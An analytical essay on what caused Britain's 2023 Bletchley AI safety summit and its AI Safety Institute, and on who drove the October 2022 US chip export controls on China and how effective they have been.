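Investigators can test several claims about the origins of the Bletchley summit against dated government statements, testimony to Parliament and interviews with people who were directly involved, although they don't have a complete set of ministry emails.

"The summit" covers four outcomes that could have different causes. Britain held an international AI summit, held it in 2023, focused it on extreme risks, and set up a permanent AI Safety Institute alongside it.

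### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, five weeks after Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| 29 March | A government white paper leaves AI to existing regulators, with no new AI law for now |
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warns in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI" |
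| 24 April | The government announces a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit during a trip to Washington |
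| 12 June | Sunak says the three companies will give Britain early or priority access to their models |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| Late August | Matt Clifford starts work as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The white paper took a light approach and treated AI mainly as an opportunity. Eight weeks later, Sunak and the heads of AI companies discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Any account of the summit has to explain that change.

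### Who had Sunak's ear

Sunak credits himself with the idea. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak recalled that he had thought about AI while working in California and wanted Britain to be well placed. Some of his officials doubted that they could organise a global summit on a new subject in six months. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, also treated the summit as the prime minister's own gamble, calling it "a big play" in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. If the civil service hesitated while Sunak pushed, the summit depended heavily on him.

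Sunak also had a national motive. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected the world to let Britain lead on AI. He added that Britain had not outbid another host, and that the alternative was no summit at all. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) gives a less flattering explanation, that convening others was the only role left to Britain because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and Britain had no leading model of its own. Both accounts explain why Sunak would want an AI summit, but one about economic growth rather than safety would have served the same purpose.

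Concerns about AI risk reached Sunak through several people. Dunn reports that Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, learned that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence. Most of these people came from AI companies, and none came from a campaign group.

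Clifford's work as summit representative cannot have caused the summit, because he arrived in the department nearly three months after it was announced. He told MPs on 8 November that he had arrived ten weeks earlier, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Dunn says that Clifford also advised Sunak on AI more generally. Advice given before the announcement could have contributed to the summit, but showing this would require evidence of what he advised and when.

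Clifford and Hassabis went on to advise Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, but Hassabis's message had changed. In November 2024 he told Starmer's cabinet that AI could solve the government's problems, and ministers responded with enthusiasm. The effect of access to a prime minister therefore depends on what the adviser chooses to say at the time and on what the prime minister needs.

### A declaration that nobody had published

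The most direct evidence for the influence of a public campaign comes from TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which describes the meeting in May between Sunak, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, he was worried by a declaration they had signed comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and wanted to know why they had signed it. TIME adds that he invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November.

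If TIME's account is right, Sunak had the extinction statement in mind when he discussed the summit. That would be strong evidence that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, helped cause the summit. But the government dates the meeting to 24 May, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days later. A wrong meeting date cannot explain the conflict, because TIME places Sunak's 12 June speech about three weeks after the meeting, which also puts the meeting in late May.

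There are four ways to resolve the conflict.

| Explanation | Evidence | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The company heads had already signed, and Sunak had heard about it | The organisers must have collected signatures before they published them | The statement could have influenced Sunak through a private channel before the public saw it |
| Sunak meant the pause letter of March | Altman had not signed that letter, and TIME's description matches the May statement | The March letter worried Sunak, but he asked the wrong people about it |
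| The sources merged the meeting with a later conversation | Sunak and the companies were in contact through June about access to models | The statement may have strengthened a plan that already existed |
| The sources remembered a general discussion of risk and added the famous statement afterwards | They were speaking long after the event, and the official record confirms a discussion of existential threats | The statement played no part in the meeting |

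The pause letter is the least likely answer. Altman had criticised it for lacking technical detail, and he headed the list of new signatories in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). An early signature is quite plausible, because the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, and collecting that many names takes more than a day. The organisers' records of when each man signed would help, as would the briefing officials prepared for Sunak before the meeting.

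Sunak's account conflicts with TIME's on two further points. He says the three men came to warn him, whereas TIME says he raised the risks and surprised them. He also says he thought about their warning overnight and told his team the next day that world leaders needed a dedicated forum. If so, he could not have invited anyone to a planned summit at the meeting itself. No summit appears in the official record, which fits his account, although a government would be unlikely to announce one that way. The record does describe Britain as well placed to lead international discussion, so he may already have had something in mind.

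Neither account deserves full trust. Sunak was speaking three years later, and he now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, which gave him a reason to remember company heads as responsible people who came forward with a warning. TIME's sources are anonymous, so readers can't check their motives.

If Sunak has the date right, he had the idea for the summit on 25 May, five days before the statement appeared, so its publication cannot have caused the idea. Anyone relying on public dates would conclude that it did, because he announced the summit eight days after the statement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) tells the story in that order, with a prime minister announcing a summit to policymakers "in a state of panic" after hundreds of experts had signed.

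The statement could have contributed to an idea formed on 25 May only if it had been signed early. If the early-signature explanation has a 40% chance of being true, the chance that the statement contributed is at most 40%. It should be lower, because Sunak was hearing much the same warning directly from three of the signatories. If there is an even chance that the written statement added something to what they told him, the chance that it helped to produce the idea is about 20%. It could still have helped later by making it easier for Sunak to announce the plan and for other governments to accept it.

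### Why 2023

Clifford, who called the moment "the calm before the storm", told MPs why the government was hurrying. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

That argument depended on ChatGPT, which had brought such models to the attention of prime ministers. It also depended on somebody being willing to act at once. The G7 countries had agreed in May to work on AI, and AI was being discussed at the OECD and the UN, but Clifford noted that UN processes usually take a long time.

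Sunak had to hold an election by January 2025, and he lost the one he called for July 2024. If the summit had been delayed by a year, a different government would have been in power, and Hassabis would have been giving its ministers a more optimistic message. The timing may therefore have determined whether Britain held a summit on AI safety at all.

Martin suggests that the summit's date also pushed the United States to act, though some reporters thought the United States had upstaged Britain. President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit, and Vice President Harris was in London on its first day when she announced an American AI Safety Institute. The order was too long and detailed to have been written for the occasion, so the summit probably affected, at most, when Biden signed it.

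### Why extreme risks

The summit emphasised extreme risks but also discussed others. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, which covered misuse of advanced AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities and loss of control over it. They also covered bias and AI's effects on society and democracy. The final declaration, as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On the UK Summit* that the declaration neglected existential risk. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed what she saw as a late shift towards nearer risks. She told Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that there had still been "a complete industry capture" of the conversation.

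The Citizens blamed Big Tech and effective altruism for this focus, based on the ties of four people. For example, two of DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's investment company. The Citizens also linked to a Politico article that connected Sunak's turn towards safety with effective altruism.

These four probably did not originate the summit's focus, because most of them arrived after Sunak had chosen it. By 12 June he was already telling a technology conference about "the most extreme risks of all". Clifford started in late August. Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and David Krueger joined a taskforce that Hogarth was already leading, and Emran Mian, a senior official who testified beside Clifford, said the government got to know Bengio through Hogarth's advisory board. The four could still have shaped the agenda.

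Hogarth is a better candidate. His essay came out six weeks before the Downing Street meeting. The government named him as chair after it announced the summit, so the appointment looks more like a result of Sunak's concern than a cause of it. But Mian told MPs in November that Hogarth had come in "about six months ago", which would be early May. If that estimate is accurate, Hogarth was inside government when Sunak made up his mind.

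The evidence does not support blaming "Big Tech" as a whole either. The three companies building the most advanced models had Sunak's attention, but at least one larger rival, Meta, wanted a different summit. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Martin also saw Meta at the summit in force, arguing the optimistic case.

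British policy is a more ordinary explanation for the summit's focus. The white paper left everyday harms to existing regulators, such as the data protection and medicines authorities. Mian told MPs that the gap was in safety, where no regulator could test a powerful new model before its release. Clifford liked an approach that put the burden on a few very large companies and left small firms alone. A Conservative government could take extreme risks seriously without regulating the rest of the economy. A summit on hiring software would have raised awkward questions about why the government had no AI bill, though the MPs raised those questions anyway.

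One official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots launched nuclear weapons. Officials could therefore have started worrying about loss of control because of films rather than the work of a think tank. This makes the summit's roundtable on loss of control weaker evidence of the AI safety community's influence than the equivalent phrase in Biden's executive order.

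The best evidence that the community influenced the summit comes from the preparation. Mian said that officials had relied on a small set of outside technical organisations, some of them tiny, and that the taskforce's early work had shaped all the roundtable discussions. The Citizens names Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which effective altruist funders supported, as one of the government's technical partners. Mian, an official with no need to advertise outside help, and The Citizens, an opponent that disliked it, thus agree that such groups contributed. The help came after the choice of theme, but it would have been hard to run detailed sessions on loss of control without people who had studied it.

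### How a taskforce became an institute

The institute grew out of the taskforce of 24 April, which the government had modelled on its Covid vaccine taskforce. The taskforce came a month before Sunak met the company heads and five weeks before the extinction statement, so neither can have created it. It had mixed aims at first, and the government's record of the May meeting linked it to both better public services and AI safety.

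Over the next six months the taskforce became mainly a safety body, and then a permanent one. Mian argued for a public institute because companies under commercial pressure should not judge the safety of their own models, the science of testing was young enough to need public money, and the state needed its own expertise. Clifford added that private firms lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats. These are ordinary arguments for public regulation or research, and a civil servant could have made them without any contact with the AI safety community.

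Outside work probably mattered more in hiring. Mian said the government had worried about attracting good people and had been pleasantly surprised. By 2025 the institute's chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had earlier helped build GovAI. Her career fits Dafoe's prediction that trained people would matter more than written blueprints, but it does not show that the institute would have failed without her.

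The summit added less than its prominence suggests. Sunak announced the institute a week before the delegates met, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, so the institute did not depend on their agreement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised in June to give access to their models. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to testing before release, but Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how this went beyond the earlier promise. The summit did give the taskforce a deadline, and Mian said his staff had wanted early findings ready for the summit.

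### Four verdicts

The last column of the table gives estimates of whether each outcome would have happened without the AI safety community's campaigns, grants and placements of 2022 and 2023. The estimates leave in place the AI companies and the older writings that influenced their founders, because without them the history of AI itself would be different and nobody can say what would have happened.

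| Outcome | Most likely main cause | Confidence in that cause | Chance of the outcome without the community's recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain held an AI summit | Sunak's decision, prompted by the company heads | High, about 90% | 80% |
| It took place in 2023 | ChatGPT, and Sunak's insistence on six months | Fairly high, about 80% | 70% |
| It centred on extreme risks | Warnings from the company heads to a receptive prime minister | Moderate, about 60% | 50% |
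| A permanent institute for testing AI followed | The existing taskforce, which Sunak and Hogarth turned towards safety | Fairly high, about 75% | 60% |

These percentages are judgements, and the Downing Street papers could overturn them. An early May memo from a safety group proposing a summit would sharply lower the 80% in the top row. A record showing that Sunak's staff chose the theme to suit the white paper would raise the 50%.

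The figures are also consistent with a contribution that was fairly large but not decisive. If there was a 50% chance that the summit would have centred on extreme risks anyway, there was an equal chance that it would not have. That could be an excellent return for a funder who spent a small fraction of the summit's cost, provided that the focus was worth having.

### The summits and the institute since 2023

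Clifford told MPs that the next two hosts, South Korea and France, had agreed to host on the basis that theirs would be AI safety summits, though the choice was up to them. South Korea's 2024 summit kept much of the agenda. France's 2025 summit in Paris moved away from it, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. India's 2026 summit gave more attention to what AI could do for health, education and farming in poorer countries. Sunak says he is relaxed about the changing themes and glad that leaders still meet. The series has lasted, but its focus on extreme risks weakened once other governments were in charge, which fits the view that it had depended on a few people in London.

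The institute has stayed closer to its original purpose. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and retained some of the team behind the summit. According to TIME, by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three before their public release, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. But it could not certify that a model was safe, and it often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them. It also asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but withdrew the request when the companies refused.

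Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, which could have given the institute a legal right to information, but it has not introduced them. No British law required Anthropic to submit Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to the institute for evaluation, but it did so when it developed the model, according to *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026).

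## Who caused the October 2022 chip export controls, and whether they worked

The American chip export controls of October 2022 bind exporters by law, whereas Britain's institute depends on the goodwill of AI companies. People with ties to the AI safety community held White House posts while the government was preparing the controls. The controls are therefore a good test of the view that trained insiders can change what a government does.

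### What the rule restricted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the policy on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The half of the rule on finished chips required exporters to get a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or any listed item meant for a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered some chips made outside the United States.

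The other half covered chipmaking. Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that produced advanced processors (roughly the 16-nanometre generation and smaller) or advanced memory. Officials would deny licences for Chinese-owned factories by default. Americans also needed a licence to help any factory in China making these chips.

The bureau gave military and human rights reasons, stating that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not the danger of people losing control of AI. The argument from distinctive wording, which works fairly well for Biden's executive order, therefore provides no reason to credit the AI safety community with these controls.

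The policy also had precedents. Khan (2020) listed several in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. The US government restricted sales to China's national supercomputing centres in 2015. In 2018 it cut off Fujian Jinhua, a memory chip maker accused of stealing trade secrets, and engineers from American equipment companies left its new $6 billion plant. The company stopped operating the next year. The government restricted sales to Huawei, the telecoms company, in 2019. In 2020 the Trump administration barred chip factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips, and it tightened controls on SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, because of its military links.

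Both parties wanted to tighten chip export controls further. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) reported that the Republican Michael McCaul was considering new restrictions while the Commerce Department reviewed its own. Ball (2025), who had advised Trump's White House on AI, told Congress that Trump had identified in 2019 the problem of chipmaking equipment. Some tightening was therefore very likely whoever won the 2020 election.

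But the earlier actions mostly targeted named organisations and military users. In October 2020, the list of goods that needed a licence for any Chinese buyer did not include graphics processors, the chips companies use to train AI. An explanation of the 2022 rule has to account for why the US moved from blocking particular buyers to blocking a whole country, and why it chose AI chips.

### A think tank and its alumni

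The case that the AI safety community influenced the controls begins with a grant Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019, of $55 million over five years, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant, and years later he put the chip controls on his list of achievements. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* includes preparing staff for important government posts among CSET's goals.

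CSET achieved that goal within two years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a study of Biden's China strategy and found that several CSET alumni had joined the administration at its start. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became a deputy assistant to the president. Tarun Chhabra ran the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy in the White House. Chris McGuire joined that team from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that advised Congress. Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, joined the administration in 2021 too.

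The sequence is close to the one Dafoe proposed. It also supports his doubts about blueprints, because the policy these people helped produce differed from the one CSET had published.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) called for strict controls on chipmaking equipment. He thought broader controls on AI chips would backfire unless the equipment controls came first, because China would respond by making its own chips. He cited a Chinese supercomputer for which export controls had stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors. China used a processor of its own design instead, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years.

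Matheny raised equipment controls with the House Budget Committee in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (2020), as part of the last of four points. In January 2021, Khan set out a full plan in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Two months later, just before he joined the government, he gave senators a short version in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan, 2021). The table compares these proposals with the October 2022 rule.

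| Document | Chipmaking equipment | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flynn, February 2020 | Strict controls, as a high priority | Only narrow controls, aimed at dangerous uses and users |
| Matheny, September 2020 | Controls enforced jointly with allies | No proposal for controls |
| CSET, January 2021 | Allied governments presume that licences will be refused | Monitor sales, but broadly allow peaceful commercial ones |
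| Khan, March 2021 | Tighter controls, jointly with allies | Tight controls on technology for human rights abusers |
| The rule, October 2022 | Presumed refusal for advanced Chinese-owned factories, imposed without waiting for allies | A licence for every sale to China above a set performance |

The claim that CSET influenced the rule's equipment controls passes a hoop test, because CSET's proposals came first and broadly match them. The proposals are not a smoking gun, because the National Security Commission also wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse licences for advanced tools, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Matheny sat on that commission, so the two proposals may share a source, but other members had no connection to CSET.

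Officials cannot have copied the chip controls from these papers, because the papers advised against anything so broad. Either the authors changed their minds once in government, or other people pushed the policy further.

### Buchanan's account

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls that a small group came to the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. He had been persuaded by a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power, and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model from the same year that seemed to confirm those laws.

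Buchanan says that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the group a lot of freedom while most of Washington was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Other departments took more persuading. He remembers someone telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but that they were dealing with practice.

He also argues that the controls made sense without any belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he says this justification was entirely true.

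Some of Buchanan's account is easy to believe. He held his conviction about computing power before ChatGPT, having argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He also volunteers mistakes. He says he would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much earlier, and in 2022 would have used the measure of chip performance that the government adopted only a year later.

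But he has reasons to present the policy as a success. It is the main achievement of his time in government, and he now advises Anthropic, among other companies. Chhabra, who has given a similar account, runs national security policy at Anthropic. The company argues publicly for chip controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

The Carnegie study provides a partial check. It warns that its interviewees may have engaged in "self-aggrandizements", and it thanks Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan for their help, so it is not independent of the people it describes. But it also draws on Treasury officials, who wanted weaker controls and had no success to claim, and they agree with the NSC staff about who pushed for the controls.

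The study supports Buchanan on the main point. The NSC's technology team had won approval for its approach in an internal paper by the summer of 2021, and had a plan for the first controls by the end of that year. It then spent most of 2022 arguing with the Treasury, whose officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, leaned toward the Treasury's view, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied hard against the plan, but Biden eventually sided with the NSC.

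The Carnegie Endowment adds a cause that Buchanan leaves out. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China reacted furiously. One official recalled that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The small group had prepared the policy, but its timing depended partly on a dispute they had not started.

The two accounts differ more on AGI. The Carnegie study reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra recalls that language models were a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was the reason for the controls that other people understood most easily. He accepts that this modelling needs too few chips for the controls to affect it much.

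Buchanan may still be right that the policy could be justified without a belief in AGI. But expectations of much more powerful AI probably motivated the people involved, and the military reasons made it possible to win over colleagues who did not share those expectations.

### Three claims in one argument

The socialist magazine Jacobin had published a more sinister version of the story in 2023. Its *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* argued that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future and therefore to preventing human extinction, were "key players" in the decision. A year later, the magazine's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* went further and described the controls as apparently "carefully directed" by CSET.

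The later version is hard to reconcile with CSET's papers. On chip sales, the Treasury officials who lost the argument were closer to CSET's published position than the NSC officials who won it. Jacobin also counted Flynn's paper as support for the policy, although Flynn had warned against broad controls on chips.

The earlier version combines three claims that need separate tests: that these particular people mattered, that their longtermist motives mattered, and that the funder's money mattered. Here, something "mattered" if without it the United States would not have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all of China by the end of 2022.

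The claim about people is very probably true (about 80%). They championed the policy for 18 months against the Treasury and Nvidia, and their internal opponents confirm it. They also acted less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, when few other officials cared about AI chips. The remaining 20% is the chance that the Pentagon, which was worried about China's armed forces, or hawks in Congress might have brought in the controls without them. Somebody else would have been much more likely to do it given a few more years. Once AI was front-page news, there was perhaps a 50% chance of a similar ban by the end of 2024 without them, although Nvidia would by then have been a richer and more determined opponent.

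The officials' motives are harder to establish. Jacobin infers them from careers, noting that Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre of longtermist research, and had written that human survival was the most important topic. But Buchanan came to AI from studying cyberattacks, and rivalry with China was enough to motivate most of the officials involved. Concern for human survival and rivalry with China can be told apart only where they would lead to different policies.

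The longtermist and rivalry motives diverge on how far ahead the United States should try to be. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it warned that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the worst risks from AI much greater, for instance through arms races. For years, American practice had been to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That policy matched the rivalry motive. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the controls would not have happened without longtermist motives.

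The belief that AI could become very powerful, which was common among longtermists, may have mattered more than their values. They took that possibility seriously before most of Washington did, so they were quicker to see why computing power was important. An official who cared only about defeating China could hold the same belief.

In an exchange on the EA Forum, insiders remembered CSET differently. One commenter had the impression that it was known for calming fears about China. Its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington supposed, and the commenter thought that effective altruists had helped because exaggerated fears made an arms race more likely. The commenter conceded that the export controls were more ambiguous. Another participant replied that the controls seemed a central example of hawkishness, since all the arguments for them were about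 beating China.

Both memories fit the documents. Khan asked senators for tighter equipment controls and, in the same testimony, recommended working with China to "avoid races to the bottom". Matheny told the House that imitating China was not a winning strategy. CSET seems to have been cautious about how strong China was but firm about keeping it from getting stronger. A person can consistently want to slow a rival down and to agree on safety rules with it, although Jacobin quoted Khan's two recommendations as a paradox.

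Funders most want to assess whether their money led to the policy. Open Philanthropy had recommended nearly $102 million for CSET by the time the rule appeared, but $39 million of that came in August 2021, after the key people had left and at about the time the White House approved their approach. Only the earlier grants could have produced the policy.

Several of the people could have reached the White House without CSET. Matheny had directed an intelligence research agency and was already on the National Security Commission. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with a well-regarded book, and McGuire came from the commission. The best evidence that the money mattered is Khan's work at CSET, where he mapped the chip supply chain in detail. Buchanan thinks such technical knowledge wins arguments in government. If there was a 40% chance that the rule needed the expertise and contacts people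 gained at CSET, and an 85% chance that nobody else would have founded such a centre in time, the chance that the money was necessary is 0.4 × 0.85, or about a third.

A one-in-three chance of having been necessary to one of the decade's main technology policies is a lot of influence for $55 million. The funder's own reasoning in 2019 also gave it some cause to fear having that influence.

### A lead measured in months

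Whether the controls worked depends on which goal they are judged against. The official aim was to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons programmes. The NSC wanted the largest possible American lead in AI, and the equipment rules were meant to hold back China's chip industry. Someone worried about extreme risks would ask whether the controls made a catastrophe less likely.

Leakage undermines some of these aims much more than others. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, so a small smuggling ring can defeat the official aim entirely. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands or more, so the same ring would make little difference. American prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, so the official aim has not been fully met. We can't tell from these cases how many chips got through, because a rise in prosecutions can mean more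 smuggling or better policing. Buchanan thought weak enforcement was the best argument against his policy, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has long been short of money. He thought the answer was to strengthen the bureau.

For the lead in AI, some arithmetic helps. Suppose that American companies have R times as much computing power as Chinese ones for training their best models, and that the amount everyone uses grows by a factor of g each year. If nothing else differs, the Chinese companies trail by

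lag in years = log R / log g

With a tenfold advantage in computing power and fourfold annual growth, the lag is about 20 months. If Chinese companies find a way to double their computing power, the lag falls by six months. Even a very successful policy therefore gains a year or two, and each leak shortens that by some months.

Events in China are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek startled investors with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and an earlier model on A100s that it had stockpiled before the first rule. R1 is therefore good evidence that officials set the limits in the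 wrong place in 2022, as Buchanan admits, but weak evidence about what happens when they set them properly.

Defenders of the controls can take this argument too far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said DeepSeek's success showed how important the controls were. If defenders would treat a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls worked and a strong one as evidence that the United States needs more of them, no Chinese model could count against the controls. A fair test needs a prediction that could prove false, such as that Chinese companies will fall further behind as their older chips wear out.

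The best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from people with no reason to praise them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites two senior executives at Chinese AI companies who said they lacked access to advanced chips. Its author, who has often criticised how the government carried out the controls, thinks that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China. China had the engineers, electricity and money to build one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but Chhabra is right that this is the proper comparison.

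By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The controls very probably account for part of that gap (about 80% likely). It is much less certain that they account for most of it, because American companies were ahead before 2022.

### The ways around

One way Chinese companies have kept up without having chips shipped to China is by renting computing power from data centres abroad, which the original rule did not prevent. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot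 would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. If they are right, access to chips still constrains Moonshot, and the United States left a large gap in its controls for four years. It is too early to judge the new rule.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around chip controls. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). If the official is right, China's progress is weaker evidence that the controls failed, but the controls are also less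 valuable. A lead in computing power produces a smaller lead in AI when rivals can copy much of what the leader's models learned.

The controls on equipment, which CSET had recommended most strongly, have done worst. In his interview with Buchanan, the host of ChinaTalk described a chart in which sales of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Part of the increase may be stockpiling by factories that expected stricter rules. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers outside the United States were selling billions of dollars of equipment a year to restricted Chinese companies, and that controls aimed at particular companies had not held back China's chipmaking enough. Three years after the rule, Ball still saw large gaps, and McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) argued at the same hearing for stronger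 controls on equipment.

Flynn's 2020 warning looks good in hindsight. The government restricted chips and equipment at the same time, but it had much stronger control over chips than over equipment. This gave China a stronger motive to build a chip industry while it could still buy many of the tools. Buchanan's alternative was to ban the equipment outright, using American jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. That might have worked better, though with some damage to relations with both allies.

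US officials have since both tightened and loosened the policy. Biden's officials tightened it in 2023 and 2024, and just before leaving office they wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to all but 18 close allies. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes how these restrictions grew. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but that spring it had also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. ITIF, which thought the ban went too far, reported in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. By August the administration had agreed to allow the sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful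 H200.

Because of these reversals, the state of Chinese AI in 2026 is limited evidence about the 2022 decision. The fairest period for judging the original rule runs from October 2022 to October 2023, when officials replaced its measure of chip performance. During that year the rule blocked Nvidia's best chips but allowed the H800, so its direct effect on Chinese AI companies was probably small. Whatever the controls have achieved came mostly from the revisions, which the first rule made possible.

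### Whether they sharpened a race

Habryka's guess that the controls did net harm is right only if China would have competed less hard without them. But China was already competing on chips before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces China's drive for self-sufficiency to at least a 2006 government plan, and notes that one Chinese equipment maker received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chhabra dates the decisive shock to the Trump administration's actions against Huawei and another telecoms company, ZTE, after which it made little sense for China to rely on American technology. He has an interest in dating the shock before his own policy, but the subsidies support his account.

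The controls probably still intensified China's effort to make its own chips. Wessner and two colleagues argued in March 2026 that the controls had given it impetus, much as the Treasury had feared. That effort also weakens the single supply chain for chips that Muehlhauser had valued. As China makes more of its own chips, later safety rules could reach less of the world's supply.

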